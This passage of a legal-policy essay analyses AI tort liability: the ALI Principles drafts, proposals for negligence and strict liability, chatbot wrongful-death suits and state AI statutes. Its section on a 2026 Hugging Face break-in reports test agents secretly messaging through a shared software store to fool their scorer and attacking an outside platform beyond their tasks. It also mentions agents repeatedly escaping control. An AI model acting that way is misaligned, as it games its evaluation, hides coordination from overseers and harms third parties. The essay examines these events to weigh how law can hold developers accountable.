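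He would require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them, such as committing fraud or locking an innocent shopper in a store. He would not impose a duty to avoid all financial and emotional harm, which might make a company liable for retiring a chatbot that its users had grown attached to. Most of this is outside the ALI project for now, because ALI limited the project to physical harm.

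Ramakrishnan's other reform is clearly within the project's scope. Suppose a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself. The family can probably find evidence that the developer was careless, but only after paying for lawyers and experts, and the expense may push them into a low settlement. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer from the chatbot's behavior alone that the developer was careless. Courts already allow similar inferences when an accident of a certain kind rarely happens without carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

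### Where the Reporters disagree

The two Reporters favor similar outcomes. Both would make it easier to sue over a clear malfunction without making a careful developer pay for every accident. But Geistfeld wants to repair products liability to suit AI, while Ramakrishnan is unsure whether it should apply to AI at all, even if courts decide that a model is a product. He is open to strict products liability for egregious behavior, as long as it adds to negligence rather than replacing it.

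Ramakrishnan doubts that a design-defect claim would focus jurors on the right question. California's standard instruction on defective design tells them to weigh the design's risks and benefits, including the cost of a safer one. But a developer doesn't design a model's numbers in the usual sense, since an automated process of trial and error finds them. The real complaint may be that the company tested too little, or that its staff failed to notice a customer planning a cyberattack, and jurors looking for a better design could miss it. They can hear a negligence claim in the same trial, but Ramakrishnan fears that the talk of design would affect how they judge it.

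Ramakrishnan is also wary of the consumer expectations test, on which Geistfeld relies. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by people injured by a fertilizer bomb, partly because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. A court could easily reason the same way about a model that helps a terrorist, since the terrorist got what he expected. Ramakrishnan would look to the safety expectations of society as a whole. Geistfeld knows this problem well and wrote a 2023 article on bystanders, which Ramakrishnan cites.

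Neither Reporter seems to have addressed a further conflict. One of Ramakrishnan's suggested definitions of a malfunction is behavior that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. That is very close to the definition that Geistfeld says creates the perfection tax. The consequences would be milder, because the developer could still persuade a jury that it had been careful. But a company that wrote detailed safety goals would again be giving plaintiffs something to use against it. The Reporters could avoid this by choosing one of Ramakrishnan's other definitions, such as behavior that would be a crime if a human did it.

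### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is probably the most persistent advocate of strict liability for frontier AI. He compares frontier AI to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which remain risky even when people take all reasonable care. He argues that in negligence cases, courts consider only whether a developer took the right precautions. If nobody knows of a precaution that would stop a model from developing a dangerous behavior, the developer escapes liability, even though it chose to go ahead.

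Ramakrishnan disagrees, because going ahead can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI company argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. The companies instead argue that they took reasonable precautions. He is right that negligence doctrine allows a claim that going ahead was careless, but it is harder to say how a jury would react if several competitors had released similar models and regulators had not objected.

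Existing law on abnormally dangerous activities doesn't fit AI easily. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and the Third Restatement excludes any activity in common use. As more companies build powerful models, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. Courts would also have to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably qualifies, but one that finds flaws in software may be as useful to the people defending the grid as to those attacking it.

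A legislature could set these obstacles aside. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, drafted a model state law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, whether or not their AI model was defective. The bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, treats helping someone make a bioweapon as a risk of the kind the law has always considered abnormally dangerous.

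Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also works better than strict liability when the harm is too large for a company to pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety programs. The company cannot lose more than its $5 billion, so each percentage point of risk adds only $50 million to its expected loss. The table shows the price of each program plus that expected loss, on the assumption that a court applying negligence would accept the $50 million program as reasonable care.

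| Safety program | Remaining risk | Company's total cost under strict liability | Company's total cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company does best with the basic program. Under negligence it does best with the advanced one, which frees it from liability. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also encourage the comprehensive program, but on his own figures it would not. Even with no precautions the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it would never spend $200 million to avoid being sued. Yet the comprehensive program would prevent $800 million more in expected harm than the advanced one, and would cost $150 million more.

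In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Weil tried to deal with this problem with a framework that includes compulsory liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer with its own money at stake would presumably charge a careless developer more. For risks too large to insure, Weil would use punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he wants people to be able to sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic."

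Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI agent disables a hospital's computers and does $20 million of damage. The evidence shows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the same failure would have spread and done $500 billion of damage. The expected value of that larger harm is $500 million, so a court might add about that much in punitive damages to the $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money to do so. But courts would have to estimate the probability of something that never happened, and depart from the usual rule that punitive damages are reserved for malicious or reckless conduct.

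Weil returned to the subject on October 30, 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), he called for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes moving some injuries out of the courts and into a federal compensation scheme modeled on workers' compensation. Officials would pay injured people fixed amounts, and state tort claims for the same harm would end. He thinks that under the right conditions this would deter harm better than negligence and spread the cost more fairly. For financial and legal AI, Logue would mostly keep existing law, with a heightened duty of care and strict liability when a system fails to carry out an instruction properly. Fixed payments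 might reduce the cost of the duplicated insurance that Geistfeld describes, depending on whether the scheme paid for losses that people's own policies already covered.

### The Advisers' views, and the problem of juries

Four of the project's Advisers have published their own views, and they disagree. Ramakrishnan counts Christiane Wendehorst of Vienna among the scholars who would largely replace negligence with other rules, including strict liability. He calls Catherine Sharkey the most prominent defender of products liability for AI. In response to the worry that jurors would look only at the design, she argues that a plaintiff can use a developer's choices about training data and testing to support a products liability claim. In a forthcoming article with Abraham, she argues that different harms call for different rules, including negligence for some and no liability for others.

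Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma would keep negligence but hold AI developers to a professional standard, like the one for doctors. That may be the best available answer to Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who objects to leaving technical standards to juries. In a negligence trial, jurors with no training in the field might have to decide how many weeks of testing a frontier model needed. But in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball grants that supporters of liability "have a point," and asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should really bear all the risks of AI.

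His objection applies more to negligence than to strict liability, under which a jury would not have to set a standard of care. Ramakrishnan would have judges dismiss weak claims early, but the difficult cases would still reach a jury. In a malpractice trial, by contrast, jurors mostly rely on what competent members of the profession do. Frontier AI lacks the licensing boards and long record of accepted practice that medicine has. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, a professional standard could be whatever those companies already do.

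## What the project could change for frontier AI companies, 2025 to December 2026

Since 2025, families and state governments have sued AI companies over a break-in by AI agents, a killing, and suicides. Judges have had to rule on some of the questions in the ALI drafts before ALI's members could vote on answers.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. Ramakrishnan counts the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, among the first major batch of tort suits about foundation models.

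In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for the mother's claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, rather than about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also allowed a negligence claim, and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

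This distinction is close to the one between content and delivery that Geistfeld thinks is unworkable for AI, and the case shows why. A missing age check is a real complaint, but most people would be more disturbed by what the chatbot said to the boy, which Conway's product ruling does not cover. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and news organizations reported in January 2026 that the defendants had agreed to settle.

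OpenAI faces a larger and still growing set of suits. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The twelve came from four counties and concern GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring many of the suits. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The proceeding's name, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, does not determine whether ChatGPT is a product.

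In August 2025 a former tech worker named Soelberg murdered his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then killed himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over his conversations with ChatGPT. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose," and its suit is now one of the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued separately, alleging that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge allowed that suit to continue.

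Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expect the suits to join the coordinated proceeding. As of early December, the court in that proceeding seems not to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

States have sued too. Florida sued first, in June 2026, on ten counts that include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that those eight mainly allege that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when it had reason to know otherwise. A state can win a case like that without showing that ChatGPT injured anyone, so tort principles would not help the judge much.

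### How an unfinished draft could matter

Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that because the whole project will take so long, the Reporters choose what to draft first with early influence in mind. Whether AI is a product or a service is a good candidate for early drafting, since a state trial judge does not have to follow a trial judge in another state or a federal judge's reading of Florida law. If ALI's members approved a section on the question, lawyers for the side it favored would cite it in their next brief, and a judge with no binding precedent could adopt it with little explanation.

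The ALI's members could vote in May 2027 at the earliest, though, and a California judge may have ruled by then. The ruling would then influence the Principles instead of the reverse, and the Reporters would have a decision to explain or disagree with. Settlements reduce the number of such decisions, which keeps the law unclear for longer but also leaves more open questions for the Principles to address.

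### A death after conversations with a chatbot

Suicides and the killing of Suzanne Adams are bodily injuries, so they fall within the project's scope. But some plaintiffs in the coordinated cases are living people who allege psychological harm. The Principles would probably not cover their claims unless they were also physically hurt, even if they had the same kind of conversations with the same model.

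OpenAI fairly clearly controlled the relevant layer of the system. It trained the model and runs ChatGPT, so it could have changed the training, the filters, the age checks or the monitoring. Control was harder to assign in *Garcia*, where one company ran the app and the mother alleged that Google had helped to build its models into it. Conway let her pursue Google as the maker of a component. A court following Geistfeld's approach would instead ask what each company could have done at its own layer.

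In a negligence case, the family has to prove that OpenAI failed to take a reasonable precaution and that the precaution would probably have saved the person's life. Unusually, they have a written record of the conversations. If a boy mentioned suicide forty times and the chatbot never ended the conversation, the jury can read all forty messages. But the transcript can't show what he would have done if the chatbot had stopped. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for institutions such as jails and hospitals that have someone in their care. A family would have to argue that the exceptions should cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, or that the old rule makes no sense when the encouragement is itself the negligence.

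When the user hurts somebody else, the argument shifts to foreseeability and duty. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack.

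OpenAI has a strong argument if the court asks whether it could foresee violence by this particular gunman. Its argument is weaker under Geistfeld's test, which looks to general categories of risk, because any company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that a few will plan violence. Foreseeability alone would still not make OpenAI liable. California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, but it relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. It is far from obvious that a company has such a relationship with everyone who uses its chatbot.

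### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most striking AI accident of 2026 fits the project much less well. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a "flag," as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI.

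Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They mostly wanted to fool the program that scored the test. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

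Nobody was hurt. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials but no sign of tampering with the public models. The company later said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

That probably puts the incident outside the Principles. Copying a dataset does not damage it in the ordinary sense, and courts often treat the cost of investigating a breach and replacing passwords as purely financial loss. The Principles might cover the incident if the agents had wiped the servers or damaged machines, as the escaped worm does in the *Lawfare* essay.

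A second problem is that the draft duty of care, read narrowly, would not cover harm from internal use. Geistfeld said in May that it applied to anyone who "distributes, provides, or releases" a model, and OpenAI had not obviously done any of these things with the experimental models in its own test. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap in products liability. The Reporters could fill the gap in the draft by adding "tests" or "uses," and may already have done so, since Geistfeld was speaking two months before the attack. An ordinary negligence claim would not depend on the draft's wording.

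If Hugging Face sued for negligence and the court accepted its losses as recoverable, control would be easy to establish, because OpenAI built the models, ran the test and was responsible for the isolation. Breach would depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand. METR's report is of limited use here, because it covers what the agents did, not how OpenAI responded or what it planned to fix. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. If Bonta can prove all that, a jury could find OpenAI careless without understanding the models.

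But Bonta did not plead negligence when he sued on November 16. He relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. He therefore does not have to show that OpenAI breached a duty to a particular victim who suffered a particular loss. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes.

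The fines could be small. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. He says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count very differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. Even so, the fines probably matter less to OpenAI than the court orders Bonta wants, which would make it change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

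OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That argument would help OpenAI only a little in a negligence case. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a sensible precaution.

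Four advocacy groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The complaint's examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police, neither of which involves an obvious physical injury. The most prominent litigation over runaway agents is therefore developing outside the area that ALI chose to cover. Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, which covers conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, would fit these incidents better than the project does.

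### Working with statutes

Legislatures have started to settle some questions of AI liability. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not answer a suit in California by saying that its agents acted on their own. It could still argue that it had been careful, that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that something else caused the loss, so AB 316 doesn't create strict liability. The law mostly confirms what tort scholars already thought, which is that a developer can be negligent even when the model made the last decision.

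California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are about disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Geistfeld thinks these laws may be one of the most important ways for regulation and tort law to support each other. A company's safety practices normally stay private until a lawsuit forces their disclosure. He argued that if companies have to publish their precautions, courts can build the better ones into the standard of care and encourage "a race to the top."

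Suppose one developer announces that it cuts off all internet access whenever it tests a model's hacking skills. A rival doesn't, and its agents escape and disable a hospital's equipment. The injured patients can use the announcement to show that the precaution was known and affordable. But the first developer may anticipate this. If every published precaution can become a legal minimum, including for the company that published it, lawyers will recommend vague language. How well Geistfeld's idea works probably depends on how much detail the statutes require.

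SB 53 also has a gap much like ALI's. As signed, its duty to report a loss of control applies when someone dies or is injured. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would not automatically have to be reported.

Congress could pass a law that would leave judges with much less need for a theory of which kinds of information are products. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Companies that deploy AI could be liable for misusing it. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce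 it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

Other federal efforts would instead limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the White House later published a framework for national legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state's tort law, but an act of Congress can override it. Geistfeld accepts that tort law must give way when it conflicts with such an act. If Congress overrode only state statutes written for AI, such as SB 53, and left ordinary negligence law in place, the Principles would matter more than they do now, because states would have to rely mostly on the common law. If Congress also barred negligence claims, the Principles would have little left to guide.

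### Catastrophic risk

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Weil's proposals for compulsory insurance and for punitive damages after near misses would partly address this problem. Suits like California's might also help, since a judge can order a company to fix its testing before anyone is hurt. But the judge would then have to supervise AI research, which few judges are equipped to do.

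Ramakrishnan sees a further problem that he thinks neither judges nor legislators can solve by changing the liability rules. Society relies heavily on developers to find out how their models are dangerous, but investigating a risk creates documents that can later show a jury that the developer knew about it. A developer that never investigated can say it didn't know. Negligence law partly addresses this, because a company is also liable for dangers it should have known about, and failing to test can itself be negligent, but the plaintiff then has to prove what testing would have found.

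The events of 2026 give his argument some support. Bonta's office says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents, and accuses the company of refusing to provide details of the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether fear of lawsuits was the reason, but the company had an incentive to withhold details, since the eight states that sued in October used its own admissions about Hugging Face against it. METR's investigators also wrote that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

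Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI brought in METR within weeks of the attack, when it must have expected to be sued, and gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Geistfeld pointed out that lawsuits can also uncover what a company would rather hide. But he too warned that badly designed liability could hold back work that makes AI safer, and said the aim should be to "chill the unsafe practices."

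Ramakrishnan concludes that liability after harm occurs is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He calls for regulation beforehand, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts empowered to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks. METR had no such power. OpenAI invited METR's investigators, set the dates they could examine, and could remove anything confidential from what they published.
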